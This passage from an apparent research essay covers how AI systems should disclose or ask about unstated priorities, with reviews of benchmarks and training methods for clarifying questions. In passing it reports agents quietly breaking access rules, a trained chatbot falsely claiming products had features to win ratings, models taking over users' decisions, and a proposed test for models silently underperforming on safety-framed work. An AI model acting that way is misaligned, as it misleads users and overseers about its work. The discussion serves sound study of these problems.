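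The disclosure rule also needs a threshold for how much a priority must affect the result, or users will get a notice with every answer. The assistant can test this effect by repeating the selection with a different priority. Suppose it has £500,000 to allocate and first picks the proposals that serve the most residents per pound, then picks again, putting people with the fewest alternatives first. Nine proposals costing £320,000 are selected both times, but the other £180,000, or 36 per cent of the money, goes to different projects. If the threshold were 10 per cent, the assistant would have to disclose its choice of priority, though it would not have to if only £20,000, or 4 per cent, had moved.

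Money can't be the only measure, because a £15,000 ramp would use just 3 per cent of the budget, yet somebody might be unable to get into the library without it. The threshold should also cover any serious or lasting loss to a person. There is also a loophole, because the assistant chooses which other priority to test and could pick one almost identical to its own. Taking the alternatives from the council's earlier plans, or from the reasons residents give in their proposals, would make that harder.

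The disclosure should be a sentence or two beside the result, naming the priority, the main alternative and what would change under that alternative. It also has to reach someone who will read it, unlike the assumptions that the Veterans Affairs model wrote down.

A rule about who may answer is harder to write, because an assistant can rarely check anyone's authority. It can ask the officer whether the council has adopted criteria or who should choose them, and normally accept her answer. If other people will bear the consequences, it should keep her answer with the results so that a councillor or resident can later see who set the priority.

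Sometimes nobody is available to answer, for example when the assistant is running overnight. The Model Spec tells a model to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict, but that rule doesn't cover a choice between playgrounds and lifts, and doing nothing would waste the night. The assistant can shortlist the nine proposals that would be chosen under either priority and leave the rest undecided. If waiting would do serious harm, as in an emergency, it should take the more cautious option and explain why.

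The exemption for trivial choices should cover anything that is easy to undo and affects only the user, such as the order of her emails. She should also be able to turn off the notices for her own affairs. It is less clear that she should be able to turn them off for decisions about the council's money, where a one-line statement of the priority seems a small burden even if she doesn't want to discuss it.

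A rule along these lines, offered only as an illustration, might read:

> When a request asks a model to rank, choose, allocate or plan, the model should check whether an instruction, policy or known preference settles which priority comes first. If none does, and another reasonable priority would change more than a tenth of the result or cause someone a serious or lasting loss, the model should state the priority it used, the main alternative and what would change. It should also ask the user to choose, or to name the person entitled to choose. If nobody can answer in time, it should take only the steps that every reasonable priority supports. If waiting would do serious harm, it should instead take the more cautious option and record why. This rule does not apply to choices that are easy to undo and affect only the user.

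Anthropic's objection to narrow rules applies to this one. A model trained on it might learn to produce a disclaimer without working out what the officer needs, and people who see too many notices soon stop reading them. The figure of a tenth is also a priority that somebody has to set, but anyone can see it and argue for a different one, which isn't true of a weight hidden in a model.

Under this rule, the officer would get her selection straight away, with a note above it: "I've chosen the 15 proposals that serve the most residents for the money. Nine of them would also win if you put people with the fewest alternatives first, but the £180,000 for the other six would go to different projects, including the library lift. Has the council agreed which matters more?"

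## Testing whether models ask, assume or leave the decision to the user

A written rule can't show whether a model would put that note above the council officer's list. To find out, researchers have to give models incomplete requests and record what they do. Several groups have done this, and in most of their tests the models usually carried on without asking. But the researchers mostly removed facts or instructions with a correct answer, then checked whether the model recovered them. A missing priority may have no correct answer, so it needs a somewhat different test.

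### Agents that finish the job and break an unstated rule

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how different kinds of gap affect AI agents. It contains 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder, transcribing audio and triaging email. Each task has one full version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The context is the files, sources and tools the agent should use, and the constraints are the limits on what it may open or change.

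In the full version of one task, the agent has to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it has to "pick a suitable summary" of the file. In the version with a missing goal, it gets the file's name but no instructions about what to do with the file.

Huang and colleagues tested five models: two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and GLM-5.3. They combined each model with four harnesses, the programs that pass instructions to a model and carry out its actions. Each combination attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Automatic checks recorded whether the agent completed the task and whether it kept to the constraints in the full version, even if it never received them.

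| Version of the task | Completed it | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Unclear goals cut completion by an average of 57.2 percentage points across the ambiguous and missing versions. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but cut compliance by 73.0 points.

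A user is likely to notice if a task is unfinished, but finished work may show no sign that the model broke a rule. In one task, a DeepSeek model wrote twelve byte-for-byte identical reports, although it had broken the access rules in five of the runs. Similarly, if the owner of the lock company forgot to mention the promise of lifetime repairs, he might get a complete and sensible-looking strategy that abandons that promise.

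The 73-point fall makes the agents' behaviour look worse than it was. In the full version of a meeting-scheduling task, the agent may not open certain protected profiles, and the tool descriptions explain that it doesn't need them. The version with missing constraints removes the ban and the explanation, and tells the agent to use any such material "that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction fails the compliance check, though most human assistants would probably have done the same. The 46.6 per cent for ambiguous constraints is more informative, because in that version the agent was still told not to retrieve clearly secret material, though the tool descriptions made the protected files look relevant.

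### How much a question could have recovered

The agents in these runs could ask questions, but nobody answered. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated how much answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asked for information or permission, they replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the same task. They left the other runs' results unchanged. For example, an agent that asks what to do with the file and then stops has failed, so its run would normally score 0. If the same model and harness succeeded in two of their three attempts at the full version, the run scores 0.67 instead.

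| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent asked | Did both, as observed | Did both, estimated with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

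Answers help a lot when the goal is missing, because nearly a third of the agents asked for it, but they hardly help when constraints are missing, because agents asked about those in only 4.9 per cent of runs. The full versions matching those runs succeeded 64.8 per cent of the time, so the gain was 3.2 points (0.049 × 0.648). If every agent had asked, the same method would have given a success rate of 76.5 per cent, the rate for the full version.

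An agent without a goal has an obvious reason to ask, because it doesn't know what to produce, but an agent that lacks only a constraint can do the whole job without noticing that anything is missing. An AI given a list of tickets and told to "triage these" is probably closer to the second case, because it can rank them without learning what the manager cares about.

The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the user's answer supplies everything that was missing and that the agent then does as well as if it had known from the start. It also leaves out the time and effort the exchange takes and any rule the agent broke before it asked.

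An unfinished task is not reliable evidence that an agent has handed a decision back to the user. In 141 runs of GLM-5.3 with one harness, all with the goal missing, the agent followed the rules but left the work unfinished 112 times. It asked a question in 55 of those 112 runs.

The harness can matter as much as the model. Across the six incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3 per cent of its runs with the NullClaw harness and 3.0 per cent with OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often with NullClaw (10.5 per cent) than with OpenClaw (19.4 per cent). NullClaw accounted for nearly all the variation between harnesses, so a different selection of harnesses might have shown less. Still, a company that wants to know whether its assistant asks questions should test the finished product as well as the model.

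### Research reports that answer a different question

A wrong guess wastes more time when the AI works for a long time before showing a result. Deep research agents, for example, search and read the web, then write long reports with citations. To learn what people leave out of their requests to these agents, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers. The participants rewrote any query that produced an unsatisfactory report until they got what they needed. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information missing from the original. The missing information concerned scope (such as a time period or place) in 45 per cent of those cases, a technical term in 37 per cent, and a preference (such as the criteria for a comparison) in 33 per cent.

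Wen and colleagues removed or blurred the same kinds of information in questions from three existing benchmarks and gave the questions to three agents. A language model sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no awareness of a gap. On a sample of 192 responses, its labels agreed very closely with human ones (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement). The table gives the share of responses in each category when all the applicable kinds of information were missing, as ranges across the three benchmarks.

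| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

The results for preferences are the most relevant to priorities. When only a preference was missing, no agent asked about it in more than 2.1 per cent of its responses on any benchmark, and between 61.5 and 96.3 per cent of responses showed no awareness that it was missing. But removing preferences also harmed the reports least, and the loss was often too small to distinguish from chance. Some of these preferences were only about the answer's format, and an agent that guesses a format and continues is probably doing what most users want.

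Other omissions did more harm. One question asked about the benefits and risks of an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the researchers removed the mention of the operation, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The agents' citations generally supported their claims about as well as before, so a reader could check every reference in such a report without discovering that it had drifted from the original question.

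In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of a gap. Stating assumptions may not be the cause, because agents may notice a gap only when it is large, as Wen and colleagues suggest. Their scoring also compared each report with the original question, so an agent got no credit for telling the reader what it had assumed.

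The finding does suggest that disclosing an assumption helps the user less after a long job. If the agent says how it weighted the tickets, the ticket manager can fix the order in seconds by swapping two of them. But a researcher who reads on page one that the agent assumed the wrong disease has to run the whole search again. Before starting a search like that, an agent should usually ask about any assumption that would change most of the report.

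### Penalising needless questions

A test that only rewards questions will favour an assistant that asks them all the time. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* penalises this. Its 300 programming and database tasks have an average of 3.8 gaps each, many of which become apparent only after the agent starts work. The agent can question a language model playing the part of a human, which supplies the missing information only if the question is aimed at one of the planned gaps. Otherwise, it replies that the question is irrelevant.

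The score for asking combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall, the share of the gaps that the agent asks about. It is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 56% | 18% | 27% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23% | 42% | 30% |

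GPT-5.3-Codex asked good questions but missed most of the gaps, while GLM-5.1 found more gaps but wasted more of the user's time. If a task had about four gaps, an agent that asked fifty questions might find them all, but its precision would be around 8 per cent and its combined score about 14.

Newer models do much better. In Scale Labs' current ranking, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and Grok 4.7 scores 76.0, while GPT-5.4, the model behind one of the deep research agents, scores 9.7. Scale Labs doesn't label the measure it uses, so these figures can't be compared with the combined scores above. The improvement hasn't been steady, since GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.3, lower than the older GPT-5.5 at 39.7. But the ranking is a good reason to expect the best current models to ask more sensibly than most of the models in AM-Bench and the deep research study.

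HiL-Bench still provides little evidence about how models handle priorities, because it includes a gap only if the gap has a single, unambiguous answer. That rules out a choice between a playground and a library lift. The instructions also tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available, which few users would think to mention.

Agents did better on the database tasks than on the programming ones. Scale Labs thinks this is because models have strong habits in general programming and make confident assumptions, whereas it is easier to notice when a database task lacks a business definition. If that is right, models may be especially bad at noticing missing priorities in familiar work, such as sorting emails or drafting strategies, because they have a ready answer.

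In their survey of related benchmarks, Huang and colleagues describe LHAW, which removes information from long tasks and lets the agent ask for it, and AppWorld-UL, which also covers whether an agent seeks approval and admits that a task is impossible. Another benchmark, UnderSpecBench, checks whether agents with vague instructions act on the wrong target or exceed the scope of the request.

### Leaving important decisions to the user

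The benchmarks for agents mostly concern work that somebody wants done correctly. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, also covered personal decisions. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their own future through their actions, and they test six kinds of behaviour that might support it:

- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding the manipulation of users' values
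- correcting misinformation
- deferring important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries, for example by not agreeing to be a user's partner

For each of the six, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, following the researchers' instructions and examples. It then scored them for quality, and the researchers kept the best 2,000. They sorted these into 500 groups of similar messages and used the most typical one from each group. Each model under test answered each message once, and OpenAI's o3 graded the answers. Every answer began with 10 points and lost points for each listed fault. In the learning tests, for example, a model lost 7 points for giving away the final answer.

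The 20 models scored an average of 12.8 per cent for asking clarifying questions, and 12 of them scored below 10 per cent. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9 per cent, about twice the next-highest score. But its score dropped with almost any addition to the user's message, such as a word limit.

The models' average score for deferring important decisions was 38.7 per cent. Anthropic's models averaged 60.7 per cent, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, xAI's 21.4 and OpenAI's 21.2. Scores could vary as much within one company. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8 per cent and its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5. A typical answer expressed hesitation about deciding for the user but still recommended a course of action.

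Several newer generations have since replaced all these models, which include Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The HiL-Bench ranking suggests that models have become better at asking questions, at least in technical work, but it isn't evidence that they have become more or less willing to make a user's decisions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a broader successor, builds on methods that judge whole conversations instead of isolated answers. That should suit personal decisions better, because a good adviser might ask a question first and give an opinion later.

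Sturgeon and colleagues concede that some users could prefer an assistant with a lower score. An experienced user may know that her request is ambiguous and still want the most useful answer the model can give in one reply, because she would rather correct a wrong assumption than wait for a question. This is a serious objection to using the score as a target. Every message in the clarifying-questions test lacks something crucial, so a model that always replied with a specific question would score very well.

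The same objection is stronger for important decisions. In early trials the models consistently declined to decide, so the researchers gave each imaginary user reasons for wanting a decision, such as stress. Each user also says they will act on the answer. A model therefore gets a high score only if it goes against the user's clearly stated wish.

A model should sometimes leave the decision to the user. If it has read only one paragraph about a person's job, it knows too little to decide whether they should resign, and resigning is hard to undo. But the test would penalise a direct opinion even when a woman has spent two years thinking about leaving her husband and wants to be told what her account suggests. A low score is good evidence that a model readily takes over decisions, but it doesn't show how often users would be better off if the model refused.

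Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people grade 900 of the answers. On important decisions, o3's grades matched the average human grade fairly well, at 0.72 on a scale similar to kappa. But the people used much the same grading instructions as o3, so the agreement suggests that the instructions are clear. It doesn't show whether users would want an assistant that follows them.

### The same task under two descriptions

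A model may also apply a priority that it never mentions and that its user wouldn't expect. Asking the model about its priorities is an unreliable way to detect this. A tester could instead give the model the same tasks under two descriptions, such as coding tasks presented once as safety research and once as research on making AI more capable. If the model consistently completed less of the work under one description and never told the user, it would be treating that kind of work as less important.

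If the quality of a model's work consistently differs when only the description in the request changes, the description is the likely cause. A single piece of poor work wouldn't show this, because models fail at hard tasks for many reasons. The comparison can't by itself identify the priority responsible. The same method could show whether a model ranks tickets differently when a message calls the customers "enterprise clients" instead of "users".

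### A test for unstated priorities

These benchmarks provide most of what is needed to test for unstated delegation. The tester would write two versions of a request, such as ranking a list of tickets, with the priority left open in the first and stated in the second. In the first version, the model should name the priority it used, ask about it, or do only the steps that would be the same under any priority and explain what it left undecided. In the second, it should just do the work. A model that adds the same notice to every response would gain credit on the first version and lose it on the second.

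The tester would also need to know the model's default, which can be inferred from a series of choices, much as the triage researchers inferred a cost ratio. The default should earn no points, since there is no correct weight for severity, but the tester can use it to check the model's disclosure. If the model's notice lists equal weights for severity and customer numbers but the model keeps putting severe tickets first, the notice is misleading and should earn nothing.

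Next, the tester would state a different priority and check whether the model's decisions change. If the model apologises and promises to put customers first but returns the same list, it fails this part. Finally, the test must also include trivial requests, such as putting three bullet points in order, where the model loses marks for asking any question.

Adding two versions would make the test fairer to users who don't want questions. In one, a company policy in an attached file settles the priority, so the model should look it up. In the other, the user writes "use your own judgement, I'll fix anything I don't like". A question then counts as needless, but one line stating which priority the model chose doesn't, because the user may need it to know what to fix.

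### One item worked through to a score

The results in this example are invented. The tester writes seven pairs of support tickets, each with one ticket that is more severe and one that affects more customers. In one pair, the more severe ticket scores 4 points higher on severity and 6 points lower on customers affected, so the two tie when severity has a weight of 6/(4 + 6), or 0.6. Putting the more severe ticket first implies a higher weight, as with tickets A and B. The other pairs tie at weights from 0.2 to 0.8. The tester presents each pair in both orders, in separate conversations, so that a tendency to choose the last option isn't mistaken for a priority.

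| Lead on severity | Lead on customers | Weight at which they tie | Model's first choice by default | Correct choice at a weight of 0.35 | Model's choice when told 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.2 | Severe | Severe | Severe |
| 7 | 3 | 0.3 | Severe | Severe | Severe |
| 6 | 4 | 0.4 | Severe | Widespread | Severe |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | Severe | Widespread | Widespread |
| 4 | 6 | 0.6 | Severe | Widespread | Widespread |
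| 3 | 7 | 0.7 | Widespread | Widespread | Widespread |
| 2 | 8 | 0.8 | Widespread | Widespread | Widespread |

By default, the model puts the severe ticket first in the five pairs that tie at a severity weight of 0.6 or below, and the widespread ticket first in the other two. Its default weight on severity is therefore between 0.6 and 0.7.

To measure disclosure, the tester asks the model to rank a longer list of tickets ten times without stating a priority. In six replies, the model correctly says that it gave severity about two-thirds of the weight and names a ticket that would move up if customer numbers counted for more. In one reply it wrongly claims to have used equal weights, and in three it doesn't mention the weights. When the tester repeats the request ten times with the priority stated, the model adds an unnecessary question once. Its disclosure score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

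**Correction.** The tester then tells the model to give severity a weight of 0.35. Three of the seven choices should change, and two of them do. The other four stay the same, as they should, so the model scores 2/3, or 0.67. Counting all the correct choices would give 6/7, which overstates how well the model applied the correction, because a model that ignored it completely would still get 4/7.

**Needless questions.** On ten trivial requests, the model asks a question twice, for a penalty of 0.2.

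One way to combine these is to average the scores for disclosure and correction, then subtract the penalty:

(0.5 + 0.67)/2 − 0.2 = 0.38

A model that follows corrections equally well but never discloses anything or asks a question would score (0 + 0.67)/2, or 0.33. A model that always asks a question would score 0 for disclosure, because it doesn't distinguish between the two versions of the request, and would lose a full point on the trivial requests, for a total of −0.67.

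The silent model scores surprisingly close to the one that usually discloses its priority. If the tester halved the penalty for needless questions, the scores would be 0.48 and 0.33, and the gap would be three times as wide. Someone who sends an assistant fifty small requests a day might want the full penalty or a larger one, while a hospital that uses it to rank patients might accept many needless questions to get one disclosure that matters. The tester should therefore publish the three scores separately, along with the recovered default, so each buyer can weigh them.

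A good test would also use real people to set the penalty. In most of these benchmarks, a language model plays the user or nobody replies, so the results can't show how long people take to recover from an interruption or when they stop reading notices. A tester could have a few dozen managers rank tickets with assistants that differ only in how often they ask, then compare the time the managers spend with the number of rankings they later regret.

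## Training models to ask, disclose and hand back

If a test shows that a model ranks tickets without naming its priority, the developer can try to train it to do better. In much of this training, the model writes several answers, the answers are scored, and the developer adjusts the model to write more like the high-scoring ones. The model will therefore learn to state its priorities, or ask about them, only if that scores better than choosing without telling the user. Scores based on users' ratings may not favour it.

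### What user ratings reward

Sharma and colleagues, who measured how often people hand personal decisions to Claude, also sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions had a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held for all three kinds of distortion and was consistent across subjects.

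Users rated conversations well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that they had already acted against their own values. Someone may like a ready-to-send message that Claude writes but regret sending it an hour later, so a thumbs up given before they send it won't reflect that regret.

These ratings may reflect a liking for clear answers rather than for having decisions made for you. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that asked a question instead. *Feedback by Design* (2026) makes the broader point that training relies mostly on coarse signals like these. If a manager gives a ranked list a thumbs down, the developer can't tell whether the manager disliked the order, the length or the lack of explanation.

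Developers commonly use ratings to train a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people would prefer and scores the main model's answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 3,600 conversations that invited a model to take over a judgement or decision, and kept the 360 most likely to lead a model to do so. Sonnet 4.5 answered each one 32 times, and the researchers used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from groups of up to 32. Selecting from a larger group imitates training harder on the preference model's scores.

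The share of the preference model's favourite answers that took over the decision hardly changed as the groups grew. If half of Sonnet's answers took over, a preference model that always favoured handing the decision back would find an answer that did so in practically every group of 32, since the chance of a group without one is about 1 in 4 billion. The real preference model did about as well as picking at random. Training on it would probably leave the habit about as common as before, while training directly on thumbs up might strengthen it. The 360 conversations were chosen to provoke the problem, so they don't show how often it would arise in normal use.

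*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tracked this damage during training. Its chatbot advised simulated shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought something unsuitable scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have done scored 0.8. As the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on ratings given at the end of each chat, satisfaction kept rising while the average score fell below zero. In one chat, the trained model claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper needed, but neither did. Another AI model supplied the ratings, so the experiment is better evidence of what such training can do than of how easily people are fooled.

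### How CIGAsk scores a question

A developer can score a model's question by how much its answer helps, instead of using satisfaction ratings. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) does this with a method called CIGAsk. In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, a past loss that can reduce future tax, from a table with one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The user wants the 2019 figure but hasn't said so.

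CIGAsk trains a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each request five times, and CIGAsk scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Scoring attempts relative to their group removes the need for a separate model to estimate the reward a typical attempt should get.

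At the end of each attempt, the model receives up to 1 point for a correct answer, plus a bonus or penalty for its decision to ask.

| Request | If the model asks | If it doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Five hypothetical attempts at the ambiguous tax question have an average reward of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.61.

| Attempt | Answer | Bonus | Total | Group-relative score |
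|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which year, answers correctly | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.57 |
| Asks for "more context", answers wrongly | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.07 |
| Doesn't ask, guesses correctly | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.59 |
| Doesn't ask, guesses wrongly | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.05 |
| Doesn't ask, guesses wrongly | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.05 |

The bonus encourages any question at all, however vague, so CIGAsk adds a reward for the question's usefulness. It shows the conversation to an unchanging copy of the model, once with the user's reply and once with the reply removed, and measures how likely the copy thinks the correct answer is each time. The reward is 0.3 times the rise in log-likelihood:

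0.3 × [ln(probability with the reply) − ln(probability without it)]

Suppose the copy gives the correct figure a probability of 0.40 without a reply. If the model asks "Which year?" and the user replies "2019", the probability rises to 0.80, so the reward is 0.3 × ln(0.80/0.40), or about 0.21. If the model asks for "more context", the user just repeats the original question. If that raises the probability to 0.42, the reward is about 0.015. CIGAsk limits the rise in log-likelihood to between −0.5 and 2 before multiplying by 0.3, so the reward for a single question can't exceed 0.6.

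CIGAsk then compares the questions in the group. This group has only two, so the specific one gets +1 and the vague one −1. CIGAsk adds these values to the attempts' scores when it adjusts the wording of the questions. The specific question ends up with 2.57 and the vague one with −1.07, so the model learns to ask about the year.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, while GPT-4o played a user who knew the intended question. They tested the trained model on 1,952 questions about financial documents. The answer score measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

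| Version | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Untrained, must always ask | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Untrained, may choose | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for usefulness | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |

Telling the untrained model to ask when necessary didn't work, because it asked more often when the request was clear than when it was ambiguous. The model rarely asks if it is trained without the bonus. With only the bonus, it asks nearly as often as with both rewards but gets less out of the replies.

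The copy that scores the questions has to stay fixed. When Li and colleagues let the model being trained score its own questions, it asked about only 23 per cent of ambiguous requests and its answer score fell to 0.61. They report one training run for each version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Fewer questions, and ones people can answer

CIGAsk allows up to three questions per request, and a busy user may not want to answer that many. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to learn as much as possible from a limited number of questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and had the model question a simulated user before rewriting the description. They rewarded the model according to the share of hidden details it recovered.

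Training raised the share from 28 to 78 per cent when the model could ask one question per hidden detail. It made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask anything, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

The improvement carried over to real people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to get an image generator to reproduce a photograph, and could stop answering the model's questions whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per round with the trained model, versus 4.9 with the untrained one. They also finished about a minute and a half sooner and got closer matches. But the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, so each took more effort to read and answer.

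The reward counted every hidden detail equally, although a detail's importance depends on what the user wants the picture for. In the researchers' example, the wood of the table is a minor detail in a picture of a family at breakfast, unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue. Weighting the details by a language model's estimate of their importance hardly changed the results, but the model estimated their importance to a description of a photograph, not to a particular user's purpose.

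A question also doesn't help if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask about incomplete reports of software faults. They rewarded it for asking about the kinds of information most closely linked to a successful repair, and for avoiding stock questions, questions the report already answered, and questions the user couldn't answer. For example, a user can answer "Which Python version?" but not "What is the optimal version?", which is for the programmer to work out.

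| Questions from | Faults repaired | Questions per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the repair rate fell to 24.4 per cent, barely above the rate with no questions. Questions about priorities probably need to be answerable too, which is another reason to have a ticket manager compare two tickets instead of asking her for a weight. The users in this study were simulated too, and the researchers counted a question as answerable if the full fault report contained the answer.

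### Training from a written rule

Developers who have written down how their model should behave can use that document to make training data. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with OpenAI's Model Spec. Its method draws 8 to 13 rules at a time. One model plans and writes requests likely to make another model break a rule, and a third judges the replies. When a reply breaks a rule, the model in training is shown the rules and writes a better one. Training on the pair then makes the better reply more likely and the bad one less likely.

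The researchers built ten sets of rules, each with 277 to 720 such pairs, and trained three models on each set. The average compliance score rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for gpt-oss-20B. The models generally became less likely to refuse harmless requests, so the higher scores didn't come just from refusing more. Each pair cost about four cents to make.

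SpecAlign requires a rule that separates good replies from bad ones, but not a correct order for the tickets. It could therefore pair a reply that states the priority behind its ranking with one that gives the same ranking without stating the priority. But under the Model Spec, a model should ask or state its assumptions "as appropriate", and a judge would have to decide case by case what is appropriate. A rule with a stated threshold for disclosure would give clearer pairs.

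Wang and colleagues scored compliance with whole sets of rules, so their results don't show whether models became better at asking or disclosing. They also warn that SpecAlign passes on any bias in the Model Spec and gives the document's author more influence. If the Model Spec favoured one priority for sharing out public money, SpecAlign could train a model to apply that priority in every council that used the model.

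### Users who have no answer yet

CIGAsk requires the correct figure in the tax table, M R and colleagues require the hidden details, and CLARITI's training requires the full fault report. No such record exists for a priority that nobody has chosen. A trainer could decide that ticket B goes first and have a simulated manager say, when asked, that customer numbers matter more, but this would teach the model to elicit a priority from a manager who already has one. A manager who has never thought about which ticket should go first would also answer, perhaps on the spur of the moment, and the model would treat her answer as her settled view.

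Taking the manager's final choice as the correct answer might even make things worse, because the reward would train the model to steer her. Suppose she is equally likely to choose A or B at the start. The model asks, "Surely the severe fault should come first?" and her chance of choosing A rises to 90 per cent. If she then chooses A, the reward is the rise in log-likelihood, ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. A balanced explanation that left her at 50 per cent would bring no reward, even if it helped her understand the choice.

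*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to dealing with undecided users. It describes someone who wants an essay in a "unique" tone but can't say what that means until they have seen one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. The simulated user has a tree of wishes, from vague to specific, and can state a specific wish only after the assistant has mentioned it or shown an example. The assistant earns a point for each wish the user discovers and loses up to a point for a long reply.

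Questions such as "What tone do you want?" earned little reward because the simulated user couldn't answer them. Sets of concrete options earned more, so the models learned to offer those. Compared with the best alternatives, the trained models uncovered about 10 per cent more wishes in conversations about a third shorter. In a writing study with 75 people, participants were more satisfied and finished sooner.

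The tree still contains a right answer, but the user can't see it at first. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real people may form their wishes during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result. Their simulated user also never changes its mind, whereas the owner of the lock company might prefer steady income on Monday and the electronic lock on Tuesday, after talking to his daughter.

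The simulated users in these methods are also always the right people to ask, so none can reply that the decision belongs to the board. To learn to hand a choice back properly, a model would need practice with users who give that reply. Training would also need to reward it for finishing the work that doesn't depend on the board's decision and leaving the rest open.

### Rewards without a correct priority

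One option is to collect ratings later. Liang and colleagues did this by having a model simulate what happened after a shopper chose a product, and collecting the rating only then. The chatbot could no longer earn a good rating by raising false hopes, because its claims didn't affect the simulated outcome. Training this way raised both satisfaction and the shoppers' real benefit, and an online study with people also found improvements in both.

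Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, but the lock company's owner could look back on the same seven years as a success or a waste. Only he can say which, so a simulated outcome wouldn't be enough. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose asking real users, with their consent, about regret and progress days or weeks after a conversation. They haven't tested this, and they accept that the replies would be few, noisy and sensitive. People may also come to approve of a choice because they made it.

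Anderson and colleagues would also let users pick the assistant's role: a concierge that does the job, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them. This choice would help in training because some people want a decision made for them. Training shouldn't penalize a model for deciding on behalf of someone who chose the concierge, at least when the decision is theirs to delegate.

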